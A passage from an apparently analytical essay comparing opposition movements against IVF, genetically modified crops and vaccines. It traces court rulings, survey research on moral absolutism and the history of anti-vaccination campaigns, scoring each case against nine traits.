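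The settlement reassured people who wanted limits, but it did not satisfy those who thought embryos should not die at all. The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children still objects, in *IVF acceptable only because public isn't aware of human price tag*, that British clinics discarded 1.7 million embryos between 1991 and 2012. Regulation also cannot be necessary for acceptance, since Americans accepted IVF just as readily with very little of it. Powell's exemption for treatment is more revealing, because it suggests that even determined opponents of embryo research did not want to fight infertile couples.

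Italy is the best counterexample. In 2004 its parliament, with the support of Catholic bishops, limited doctors to three embryos per attempt, required all the embryos to be transferred at once and banned donor eggs and sperm. Campaigners forced a referendum in 2005, but the bishops urged people to stay at home and only about a quarter of voters took part, too few for the result to count. From 2009, patients got most of the restrictions removed through the courts. Sympathy for couples who want a child therefore does not always stop a well-organised church with allies in parliament from getting treatment restricted.

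### The Alabama ruling

In December 2020, a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into an unlocked storage room at the fertility clinic in the same building and removed several frozen embryos, which died. Three couples sued the clinic under the Wrongful Death of a Minor Act, an 1872 law that lets parents seek punitive damages for the death of a child. All three couples had already had children through IVF, as the Federalist Society notes, and were not opposed to it. The trial judge dismissed their wrongful death claims because he held that a frozen embryo was not a child.

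On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Burdick-Aysenne v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* Justice Jay Mitchell wrote for the majority that the court had long counted unborn children as children under the act, and that its text made no exception for those outside the womb. He also cited a clause protecting "unborn life" that voters had added to the state constitution in 2018. The ruling concerned civil damages and did not ban IVF, but a clinic that thawed an embryo or lost one in a routine procedure now risked a lawsuit over the death of a child. Several clinics stopped treating patients within days.

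Patients partway through treatment went to the state capitol to demand a remedy. On 6 March, 19 days after the ruling, the governor signed a law protecting clinics and patients from civil and criminal liability for the loss of embryos. A legislature controlled by Republicans, most of whom opposed abortion, had passed it with votes from both parties. Clinics began to reopen almost immediately.

The speed shows how much pressure patients could apply when they lost something they already had. But Cromer points out in *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem* that the legislators left the constitutional clause alone. Cromer cites a 2024 survey in which 85 per cent of Americans opposed making IVF illegal, while 39 per cent supported laws declaring that human life begins at fertilisation. Most white evangelical Protestants held both positions. The Alabama legislators likewise protected the clinics without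 deciding whether an embryo is a child.

### Opposition since 2024

The Southern Baptists passed their resolution four months after the ruling. In it, they asked members to use only methods that respect every embryo's right to life, and to urge the government to "restrain" actions that do not. The text is milder than newspaper reports that the country's largest Protestant denomination had come out against IVF. The president of a Baptist seminary, quoted by the Biblical Recorder, complained that the resolution "does not call for an end to IVF treatment".

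Texas Republicans went further in June 2026. Their new party platform, which does not bind legislators, asked the state to protect fetal life from "destructive practices, such as IVF and commercial surrogacy", The Texas Tribune reported. The platform also opposed public funding and called for clinics to report how many embryos they create, store and discard. Organised groups had worked for these positions. Texas Alliance for Life offered the party a draft on reporting in its *Resolution Calling for IVF Reporting Requirements and Embryo Protections*, and Texas Values welcomed the final language on assisted reproduction as one of its own priorities in *RPT Platform Expands Protections for Healthcare Conscience Rights, Children, and Unborn Life* (2026).

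Ken Paxton, the party's candidate for the US Senate, disowned the position within a week and called himself a "strong supporter of IVF". Nine days later he said he wanted to look into its "ethics and the morality" (Grinstein, 2026, *'We need to look more into' in vitro fertilization*). President Trump campaigned on making IVF cheaper and has since negotiated lower prices for some fertility drugs. Yet in June his health department described frozen embryos as "children who already exist" in a notice about grants for embryo adoption (Cromer, 2026, *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates, is moving closer*).

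Danielle Melfi, who leads the patient organisation RESOLVE, sees "a growing kind of political and policy movement that is anti-IVF". Jezebel's *Threats to IVF Are Ramping Up, New Report Says* reports that RESOLVE tracked 181 fertility bills in 39 states over the past year, though that total includes bills to expand access. Melfi is right that opponents now target IVF directly, whereas before it was caught up in disputes about abortion. So far, these opponents are a faction within the anti-abortion movement and have concentrated on reporting rules, discarded embryos and public money. *Why abortion opponents are turning their attention to banning surrogacy* (Luthra, 2026) describes how some abortion opponents are also seeking to ban surrogacy, a ban that would affect far fewer families. An anti-IVF movement is forming, but it is too new to count as durable, and it will probably have more success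 limiting what clinics do with embryos than banning treatment.

### Score on the nine traits

The scores below are for the United States. IVF shares most of its traits with stem cell research, and its clinics are easier to picket. The two differ most clearly in their benefits.

| Trait | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Opponents name the frozen embryo, although supporters can point to a living child |
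| Breach of a sacred boundary | Present | More than four in ten Americans call destroying frozen embryos wrong |
| Imposed exposure | Absent | Only people who seek treatment encounter it |
| Dread | Absent | Early fears of damaged babies faded as healthy ones were born |
| Benefits that its users do not feel | Absent | Successful patients take home a baby |
| Clear culprit | Partly present | Opponents can blame clinics, but the parents ask for the treatment and decide what happens to spare embryos |
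| Site or product to target | Present | Clinics have public addresses |
| Host organisation | Partly present | The Catholic Church and some anti-abortion groups object, but evangelicals are divided |
| Political opening | Partly present | State courts and legislatures can act, but there is no annual federal vote on treatment |

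## Genetically modified food: widely grown in America, largely kept out of Europe

Unlike parents who have a child through IVF, people who eat bread made with genetically modified (GM) soy gain nothing they would notice. American farmers nevertheless plant GM crops on more than 70 million hectares a year, and over 90 per cent of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton is GM. Farmers in the European Union (EU) grow a single GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, on 0.1 million hectares or less, nearly all in Spain and Portugal. The EU imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, but meat and milk from those animals need no label. The crops, companies and scientific evidence were much the same on both continents, so the setting must explain most of the difference in adoption.

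### How the crops work and whether they are safe

To make a GM crop, scientists copy a gene from another species and attach a stretch of DNA that switches it on in plant cells. They insert the gene using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants, or by firing DNA-coated metal particles into the cells. They then grow the cells into whole plants and cross the successful ones with commercial varieties.

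Most GM crops are engineered to tolerate a weedkiller, resist insects, or both. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans make an enzyme that the weedkiller glyphosate cannot block, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize uses a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* to make a protein that kills certain caterpillars. These traits save growers work or money but don't change how the food tastes.

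The American Association for the Advancement of Science, quoted by Scott and colleagues, concluded in 2012 that eating GM ingredients is "no riskier" than eating the same ingredients from conventionally bred plants. It noted that the World Health Organization and the Royal Society had reached the same conclusion. *Rationalizing the GMO Debate* reports that long-term studies have found no more harm to health or the environment from GM crops than from crops bred by other methods. Critics have a better case about farming practice, because heavy spraying on Roundup Ready fields has produced weeds that survive glyphosate, and patents give seed companies considerable power over growers.

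In a 2015 Pew survey, 88 per cent of the association's member scientists said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. The gap was wider than on any other issue Pew tested, including climate change and human evolution.

### Europe's turn, 1996 to 1999

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had not heard of GM crops, although the German Greens already opposed them. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, held more than the ordinary brand for the same price, and sold well.

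Three events in the following year changed the mood. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people and killed some of them, after years of insisting that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of Roundup Ready soybeans arrived. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, and a large share of processed foods contained soy, so shoppers could not tell which products contained the modified beans. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

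Mad cow disease had discredited the officials who were now vouching for GM soy, and Dolly made biologists seem to be moving faster than the public had agreed to, though neither had any logical connection with the soybeans. Environmental groups stepped up their campaigns in the same months, and newspapers covered GM food more often and more critically, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the opposition.

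Public opposition to GM food grew quickly in Europe. Between 1996 and 1999 the share of people opposed rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. It rose in nearly every EU country, and by at least ten points in most of them.

Some European governments began to ban EU-approved modified crops in 1997. In January the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member states. Austria banned it within weeks, and Luxembourg followed. Both used a clause that let a country suspend an approved product if it had evidence of a risk. In April some 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

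Retailers then began to drop GM ingredients. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, promised to remove them from its own-brand products. That August the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. Reviewers for the Royal Society later judged the experiment flawed, but the press took up his cause early in 1999, and by that spring every large British supermarket had made a similar promise. GM soy had no benefit for customers, so the supermarkets lost little by dropping it. They also dropped the GM tomato purée, even though customers had been choosing to buy it.

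In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers vote on EU law, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The Commission could legally have approved crops anyway, as it had in 1997, but it no longer wanted to override governments. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, a pause known as the de facto moratorium because officials never formally adopted it.

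A broad coalition was behind Europe's turn against genetically modified food. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth already had members, staff and experience with publicity. Consumer associations wanted labels, organic growers feared that pollen from modified crops would contaminate theirs, and small farmers' unions such as France's Confédération Paysanne objected to corporate control of seed. Some religious groups joined them, and Prince Charles wrote in 1998 that genetic modification "takes mankind into realms that belong to God". The protests were mostly small, but by the end of 1998 Green parties were in the governments of France, Germany, Italy and Finland.

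### Why the United States differed

One explanation is that Americans trusted their regulators. They had experienced no food scandal comparable to mad cow disease, and surveys in the 1990s found that they trusted their food authorities much more than Europeans trusted theirs. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells sold in American shops. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products and StarLink's maker withdrew it, but other GM crops continued to spread.

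Survey evidence on trust is less clear. Scott and colleagues asked Americans how much they trusted five institutions involved with GM food, including agricultural companies. Trust did not predict support for restrictions once the analysis included perceived risks and benefits. Trust may still matter indirectly, because people who trust a regulator are likely to see less risk in what it approves.

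Opponents in the United States also had fewer ways to stop a crop. Federal agencies approved GM crops under existing laws, without a vote by the states, and from 1992 food regulators treated most GM food like any other, with no special label. Campaigners turned to state ballots, but in 2012 Californians narrowly rejected compulsory labels after food and seed companies had spent more than $40 million opposing them. Vermont did pass a labelling law, but in July 2016, the month it took effect, Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule. In Europe, campaigners could try to persuade any of 15 governments, and a few governments together could hold up approvals for all 15.

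Public opinion differs less between America and Europe than policy does. In *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 presentation, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that 53 per cent of Americans, 73 per cent of Germans and 85 per cent of the French were absolutist opponents of genetically engineering plants and animals. Inbar and colleagues later reported that absolutists made up 81, 87 and 93 per cent of opponents in the three countries. Together, the figures imply that about two in three Americans oppose the practice. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that moral concern among consumers appears to be higher in North America than in Europe. A lack of moral opposition therefore cannot explain why American farmers kept planting genetically modified crops.

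The number of veto points explains the difference in policy better than public opinion does, since most people on both sides of the Atlantic object to GM food. It cannot explain the timing, because European governments had the same powers before 1996. They began using them against GM crops only after voters stopped believing official assurances about food.

### How many opponents are absolutists

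The American estimate of absolutist opposition comes from a survey that Scott, Inbar and Rozin ran in June and July 2013. They recruited 1,022 people who matched the US population on age, gender and income, kept the 859 who passed two attention checks, and then removed 56 who gave contradictory answers. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64 per cent) opposed genetic engineering. Absolutists, who wanted a ban whatever the benefits and risks, numbered 366, which was 71 per cent of opponents and 46 per cent of the 803. The survey asked about engineering "plants and animals", so some respondents may have been objecting more to modified animals than to soy.

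The researchers then described people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asked respondents how disgusted and angry each scene made them. On a nine-point scale, disgust averaged 5.48 among absolutists, 4.42 among other opponents and 2.62 among supporters. Disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents, but anger did not. For fishing that kills dolphins, which 72 per cent opposed absolutely, anger distinguished the two groups and disgust did not. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted in general, according to a questionnaire unrelated to GM food.

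In three of the four scenes, respondents were more disgusted when the person did not know that the food was GM. Scott and colleagues did not predict this and suspect that respondents blamed the seller for deceiving the customer. If so, concealment made the food seem worse, as it had with the unlabelled soy shipments in 1996.

Arguments about benefits had little effect. In a pilot study of 355 online workers, some read ten arguments for GM food before answering the questions about absolutism, and others read them afterwards. Of those who read the arguments first, 29 per cent were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Opponents found even the arguments about preventing blindness and hunger unpersuasive.

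### Disgust or unease

Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions much more strongly than disgust did (standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12). Gray and Schein took this as evidence that absolutists are really worried about harm. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) questioned whether participants had felt disgust at all, since people use the word for almost anything they dislike, and Scott and colleagues had not measured fear.

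The researchers surveyed students at the University of Pennsylvania in three rounds, three weeks apart, to make the study's purpose harder to guess. Of 141 students, 130 gave usable answers. In one of the first two rounds, the students rated how disgusting they found seven experiences, such as seeing a cockroach or mouldy leftovers. In the other, they rated specific reactions to the same experiences, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". A follow-up with 42 of the students confirmed that they understood "creeped out" as nervousness about a possible threat. In the third round, the students rated how far they agreed with absolute restrictions on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research.

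Students who were more easily creeped out tended to support an absolute restriction on GM food (a correlation of 0.25). Their ratings of how "disgusting" the experiences were, which reflect disgust in the everyday sense, had the same correlation with support. Disgust in the narrow sense of wanting to vomit, measured by combining nausea, gagging and lost appetite, had almost no relationship with it (0.03).

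With a sample of 130, the gap between 0.25 and 0.03 is unlikely to be chance, but the size of the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.40. Because the sample was students at one university, the study cannot show how common a view is in the wider public. Wanting to run away, which Royzman and colleagues also included as a sign of fear, did not predict opposition. Concern for moral purity (0.35) predicted it better than feeling creeped out did. The study is good evidence that "disgusting" is a vague word in surveys, and weaker evidence that fear drives opposition.

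Students who favoured an absolute restriction on GM food also tended to favour one on nuclear power and stem cell research. A general wariness of new technology may help explain who objects, but it cannot explain why only some technologies attract lasting opposition movements.

### Engineered insulin

Drug companies have sold genetically engineered insulin since 1982. Before then, people with diabetes depended on insulin from pig and cattle pancreases. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) gives the engineered version as a well-known example of transgenesis, because manufacturers put human genetic sequences into microorganisms, which then produce the hormone. No lasting movement formed against engineered insulin. If people had opposed modified soy because it moved genes between species, insulin should have provoked at least as much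 resistance, since the gene is human and patients inject the product every day.

Genetically modified (GM) medicine has met less opposition than GM food, and one likely reason is that patients feel the benefit of insulin within hours. Swiss voters made a similar distinction. In 1998 two-thirds of them rejected a proposal to ban GM animals and the release of GM organisms, after researchers and drug companies warned that it would hold back medicine. In 2005, when the question was only about farming, 56 per cent voted for a five-year moratorium on GM crops.

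But insulin differs from soy in other ways. Manufacturers make it in closed tanks and purify it, so it cannot spread through fields, and people take it on a doctor's prescription. Its benefits also did not remove every objection. *Stakeholders' Attitude to Genetically Modified Foods and Medicine*, a survey in Malaysia, found nearly the same level of moral concern about GM insulin (4.01, close to the middle of the scale) as about GM soybeans (4.05). In Germany, local opponents and Greens fought a factory that Hoechst wanted to build near Frankfurt to make the drug. A court halted the project in 1989 because no law yet covered such factories, and production did not begin until 1998. Meanwhile, German patients used imported GM insulin. The benefits people felt seem to have protected the drug from a campaign more than they changed opinions of genetic modification, and they did not protect the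 factory.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a harder test because its inventors designed it to help the people who eat it. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, added genes that make the grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year. The inventors arranged for poor farmers to use the rice without paying royalties, and a non-profit institute in the Philippines developed it further.

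Opponents still resisted Golden Rice, and in August 2013 protesters in the Philippines tore up a trial field. Greenpeace and the Filipino farmers' network MASIPAG argued that poor diets were the real problem, that vitamin supplements and vegetables were better remedies, and that the rice would open the way to other GM crops. Supporters made moral accusations too. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates accused Greenpeace of obstructing a crop that could save lives, and asked whether this amounted to a "crime against humanity".

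In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others then petitioned for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine, and stopped commercial planting until the government could prove that the crops were safe and that it had met every legal requirement. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, which treats a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to hold back, and did not find that the rice had harmed anyone.

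Scott and colleagues point out that hostility to corporations cannot fully explain resistance to a crop that a non-profit institute developed. The case also doesn't show that felt benefits are unimportant, because hardly anyone had felt them yet. Supporters could cite only an estimated number of children who might have kept their sight, whereas supporters of IVF could point to Louise Brown.

### The EU law on new genomic techniques

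Scientists can now edit a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. Its co-inventor Jennifer Doudna has compared it to a "surgical scalpel", and Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that others have compared the older method to a "blacksmith's hammer". In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM law also covered edited plants.

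The EU relaxed that position in 2026. Six countries voted against the new law in the Council of the EU in April (Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia), while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old GM rules until it applies on 17 July 2028.

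The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories of plants made with these techniques. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials have checked them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter the first category, so the two traits that dominate American fields stay under the stricter rules. National governments can still forbid farmers to grow authorised GM crops. *EU court affirms right of EU countries to prohibit GMO crops* (Blenkinsop, 2026) reports that the EU's highest court upheld that power in February, in the case of an Italian farmer fined €50,000 for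 planting GM maize.

The main European farm lobby, Copa and Cogeca, called the law a "landmark decision" (Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*). The Slovak government and a group led by German organic plant breeders challenged the law in court, in two cases published in September 2026 (*Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, from GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food). More than 300 organisations, experts and public figures had urged Slovakia to sue. In Britain, which has its own law on edited crops, campaigners won a High Court ruling in June that the government had unlawfully dropped compulsory labels.

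Besides safety, these groups raise objections that would remain even if edited plants were proven harmless. An Austrian seed-saving association, quoted in GMWatch's *Review 606*, warned that the EU law "opens the floodgates to a wave of patents", and the British claimants defended the shopper's right to choose.

### Score on the nine traits

European opposition qualifies as a durable moral movement because its organisations have campaigned for about thirty years and many of their objections would still apply if the food were proven safe. The table gives Europe and the United States separate scores, and these differ only in the last two traits.

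| Trait | Europe | United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Absent | Absent | Opponents cannot name anyone whom GM food has made ill |
| Breach of a sacred boundary | Present | Present | Most opponents would ban it whatever the benefits |
| Imposed exposure | Present | Present | Exporters mixed GM soy with ordinary soy, and shoppers could not tell them apart |
| Dread | Partly present | Partly present | The food makes many people uneasy, but few expect a catastrophe |
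| Benefits that its users do not feel | Present | Present | Growers and seed companies gain, while shoppers notice nothing |
| Clear culprit | Present | Present | Monsanto became the face of the industry |
| Site or product to target | Present | Present | Protesters can uproot trial fields, and shoppers can boycott products |
| Host organisation | Present | Partly present | European environmental groups, farmers' unions and Green parties made it a priority, while American support came mainly from smaller groups and organic producers |
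| Political opening | Present | Partly present | European governments could block approvals, while American campaigners relied on state labelling laws until Congress overrode them |

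## Vaccines: opposition to compulsion since 1853

In 1853, Parliament required English parents to have every infant vaccinated against smallpox. Parents who objected had no legal alternative, whereas shoppers who disliked GM food could buy something else once European law required labels. The movement against vaccination is by far the oldest of those compared here. Opponents founded a league in London in 1853, and later groups have continued the campaign, with some gaps, to the present.

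*Vaccine Hesitancy* recounts that the Royal Society rejected Edward Jenner's first report on the vaccine in 1797 for lack of evidence. But organised popular resistance took hold in England only after the 1853 act, according to *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’*. Early campaigners included John Gibbs, a hydropath (who treated illness with water), who claimed that vaccination did not prevent smallpox and made the body degenerate. John Simon, a senior government medical officer, called such critics "a kind of literary fossil" in 1857 and declined to argue with them. Doctors had been vaccinating for half a century by 1853, so compulsion explains the movement's timing better than the vaccine's novelty does.

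### Fines and protest in Britain

Gibbs was wrong about smallpox, but parents had some reason to worry about safety. Vaccinators usually took fluid from a blister on one infant's arm and scratched it into the arm of the next, and in rare cases they passed on syphilis or another infection.

The 1853 act set a fine for parents who refused vaccination, but officials seldom enforced it. From 1867 they could prosecute the same parents repeatedly until the child turned 14, and in 1871 Parliament required every district to employ an officer to find them. A fine could reach 20 shillings, more than many labourers earned in a week. If parents did not pay, bailiffs seized and sold their furniture, or magistrates sent them to prison. Wealthy objectors could keep paying, so the law fell hardest on the poor. Objectors now had a moral complaint that did not depend on medicine, because the state was punishing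 parents for refusing to let an official cut a healthy child.

The protests were largest in Leicester, where prosecutions rose from two in 1869 to more than 1,100 in 1881. A local newspaper, quoted in *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil*, described a crowd that escorted a young mother and two men to the police cells and gave them "three hearty cheers". All three had chosen prison over vaccination. In March 1885 tens of thousands of people marched through the town with banners, a child's coffin and an effigy of Jenner. Voters then elected local officials who stopped prosecuting. Leicester instead isolated smallpox patients and quarantined their contacts, and it escaped the catastrophe many doctors had predicted.

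### The conscience clause

A royal commission spent seven years on the dispute and concluded in 1896 that vaccination worked but that repeated penalties should end. Parliament went further in 1898 with an act that let parents avoid the fines if they satisfied magistrates, within four months of the birth, that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child. *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care* traces the term "conscientious objector" in medicine to this act and notes that the exemption covered parents but not doctors. The act also replaced arm-to-arm vaccination with a safer preparation grown on calves.

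The clause treated a belief about health as a matter of conscience, so parents who thought the vaccine safe but denied that the state could require it did not strictly qualify. In practice, magistrates issued more than 200,000 certificates by the end of the year. Some magistrates refused or lectured applicants, and the grievance continued until 1907, when Parliament let parents sign a declaration instead. *Changes in the Vaccination Laws* (1908) criticized the government for advising local authorities, also in 1907, to cut the fees they paid to public vaccinators.

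The clause weakened the movement without changing many minds. Parents no longer went to prison, so campaigners could no longer escort them there. People who had opposed only compulsion could now stop campaigning, which left the National Anti-Vaccination League with those who wanted to abolish vaccination itself. The league carried on for decades but never again drew crowds like those in Leicester. Britain ended compulsory vaccination in 1948.

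Fewer children were vaccinated as a result, though how many fewer is uncertain. In February 1899 the responsible minister, Henry Chaplin, told the House of Commons that the clause had had much less effect than people supposed, because vaccination had been declining since at least 1885 (*The Government and Vaccination* reported his figures). But Chaplin was defending a policy, and the exemptions had only just begun. They rose steeply once parents no longer needed a magistrate's approval, and within a few years they covered about a quarter of births.

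### *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*

The British campaigner William Tebb helped start a similar movement in the United States. Leverson, in *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, credits Tebb's 1879 visit with the founding of the Anti-Vaccination Society of America. Leverson, an officer of the society, admitted that it "languished" after Tebb left and had to be reorganised in 1895. Opponents still had local successes. In Newburgh, New York, they won an election and installed a school board that promised to ignore the state's vaccination law.

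In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered adults to be vaccinated or pay a five-dollar fine. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused both. He said that a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill and that one of his sons had also reacted badly. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in 1905 by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the Constitution does not give anyone a right to be free of restraint at all times, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. He added that a state could not require a vaccination that would seriously injure a particular person's health.

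In 1922 the court also allowed cities to keep unvaccinated children out of school. Opponents who could not defeat mandates in court asked state legislatures for exemptions. By the early 1980s every state required vaccines for school, and nearly all excused parents with religious objections. Families could therefore often avoid the vaccine, but they first had to ask a public authority for permission, and campaigners could contest the rules each time a legislature changed them.

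### Injured children and the modern revival

The modern American movement began with parents who believed that the DPT vaccine, against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, had damaged their children's brains. In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, which showed severely disabled children and their families. Parents who contacted the station formed Dissatisfied Parents Together. One of its founders, Barbara Loe Fisher, described how her son Chris had changed after his fourth dose in 1980. The group later became the National Vaccine Information Center, which still campaigns for exemptions.

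The parents had considerable influence on policy. Lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates families without requiring them to prove fault. The older whooping cough vaccine did often cause fever and sometimes seizures. Evidence that it caused lasting brain damage was much weaker. In 2006, researchers tested 14 patients with supposed vaccine injuries and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. By then, manufacturers had replaced the vaccine with one that caused fewer reactions.

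In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of them autism. The parents or doctors of eight of the children had linked the onset to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper had no comparison group, so it could not show that autism was more common among vaccinated children, but Wakefield told reporters that parents should be offered separate vaccines. The journalist Brian Deer later found that lawyers preparing a case against manufacturers had paid Wakefield, and that the published histories did not match the children's records. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and Britain's medical regulator removed him from the register.

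Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The biggest, published in 2019, followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received MMR (a hazard ratio of 0.93, where 1 means equal risk). Vaccination was voluntary in England, yet coverage fell from about 92 per cent before the scare to 80 per cent in 2003–04, which shows that fear can spread without compulsion. Coverage recovered over the following decade. The American anti-vaccine groups, which also had school mandates to oppose, later gained far more political power than their British counterparts.

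### A child with a name and a case that never happened

Arithmetic helps to explain why the parents' stories persuade people. In a region with 100,000 one-year-olds and no vaccine, nearly all of them would catch measles at some point. In the United States, 6,943 people had confirmed measles in 2026 by 3 December, of whom 775 went to hospital and 12 died, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). At those rates, measles would send about 11,000 of the 100,000 children to hospital and kill about 170. The true rates are probably lower because mild cases often go uncounted, but even if infections were three times as common as confirmed cases, nearly 60 children would die.

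If all 100,000 receive the vaccine instead, about 3,000 will still be diagnosed with autism, because about 3 per cent of American children are, vaccinated or not. If their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the year around the injection, the parents of about 250 will notice them in the month after it. Those parents can describe a healthy child who changed after an injection, and can give the dates. They may be sincere, although in this example the vaccine caused none of the 250 cases. (MMR does cause fever seizures in about 30 children per 100,000, nearly always without lasting harm.) The families of the 170 children who would have died of measles without the vaccine cannot give a similar account, because nobody can know which children they are.

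The people who benefit from a vaccine are even harder to picture than the statistical victims in the identifiable-victim donation experiments, whom participants at least knew existed. Parents may also feel more responsible for harm from an injection they agreed to than from a disease they failed to prevent. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would refuse to vaccinate a hypothetical child even when the vaccine was less likely than the disease to kill the child.

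### Purity and liberty

Evidence about autism or seizures cannot settle whether a state may compel vaccination. A person can accept that vaccines are safe and still believe that parents should decide, or think a vaccine is risky and still support mandates in an epidemic. Supporters of mandates also have a moral argument, because refusing a measles vaccine endangers infants who are too young for it and patients whose immune systems cannot respond to it.

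For *Association of Moral Values with Vaccine Hesitancy* (2017), Amin, Bednarczyk and colleagues surveyed about a thousand American parents of children under 13. They sorted the parents into low, medium and high hesitancy and measured how much weight each gave to values such as preventing harm, fairness, liberty and purity, which means keeping the body and spirit free of contamination. Compared with parents who had low hesitancy, highly hesitant parents had about twice the odds of strongly emphasising purity (odds ratio 2.11, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.31) and liberty (2.19, 1.50 to 3.21). Moderately hesitant parents also had about twice the odds of strongly emphasising purity (2.08), but did not differ significantly on liberty. Concern about harm and fairness did not distinguish the groups.

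These are correlations, so parents who distrust vaccines for another reason may have come to describe their objection in terms of freedom. The result for liberty has held up better than the one for purity. *Why we should care about moral foundations* covers Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its second study, people who valued liberty were less willing to vaccinate themselves or their children, while purity did not predict willingness. Findings also conflict on harm, which *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* lists among the values that hesitant people emphasise.

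Officials may be able to appeal to the same values. *Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy* compared the wording of Dutch vaccination brochures from 2011 to 2019 with the national immunisation register. Vaccine uptake was higher when the brochures used more language about liberty and, unexpectedly, about authority. Other things also changed over those years, so the brochures may not have been the cause.

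### How compulsion affects willingness

In *Detrimental Effects of Introducing Partial Compulsory Vaccination* (2016), Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm tested whether making one vaccine compulsory puts people off another. Their 297 participants played a game in which they could win or lose money by vaccinating against made-up diseases. Some had to vaccinate against the first disease while others could choose, and everyone could choose whether to vaccinate against the second. Among participants with a fairly negative view of vaccination, compulsion for the first vaccine caused anger and reduced voluntary uptake of the second by 39 per cent.

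A game with small sums of money is very different from a decision about vaccinating a child, but surveys and experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic had similar results. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) studied 4,629 people in Germany and the United States and found that anger at a COVID-19 mandate could make people less willing to have a flu vaccine or follow other precautions.

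Mandates can still raise total uptake. After California ended all non-medical exemptions in 2016, the share of kindergartners with every required vaccine rose from about 93 to 96 per cent in a year. The minority angered by compulsion in Betsch and Böhm's game would affect a protest group's membership more than a state's vaccination rate. The COVID-19 mandates of 2021 probably brought many such people into the opposition. In Pew surveys, support for requiring MMR in public schools fell from 82 per cent of Americans in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2023, with nearly all the decline among Republicans.

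### Fetal cell lines and religious bodies

Some religious objectors refuse vaccines because manufacturers grow the viruses in cells derived from aborted fetuses. The rubella, chickenpox and hepatitis A vaccines used in the United States rely on cell lines that scientists started in the 1960s with tissue from two fetuses. The cells have multiplied in laboratories ever since, so making more vaccine requires no further abortions.

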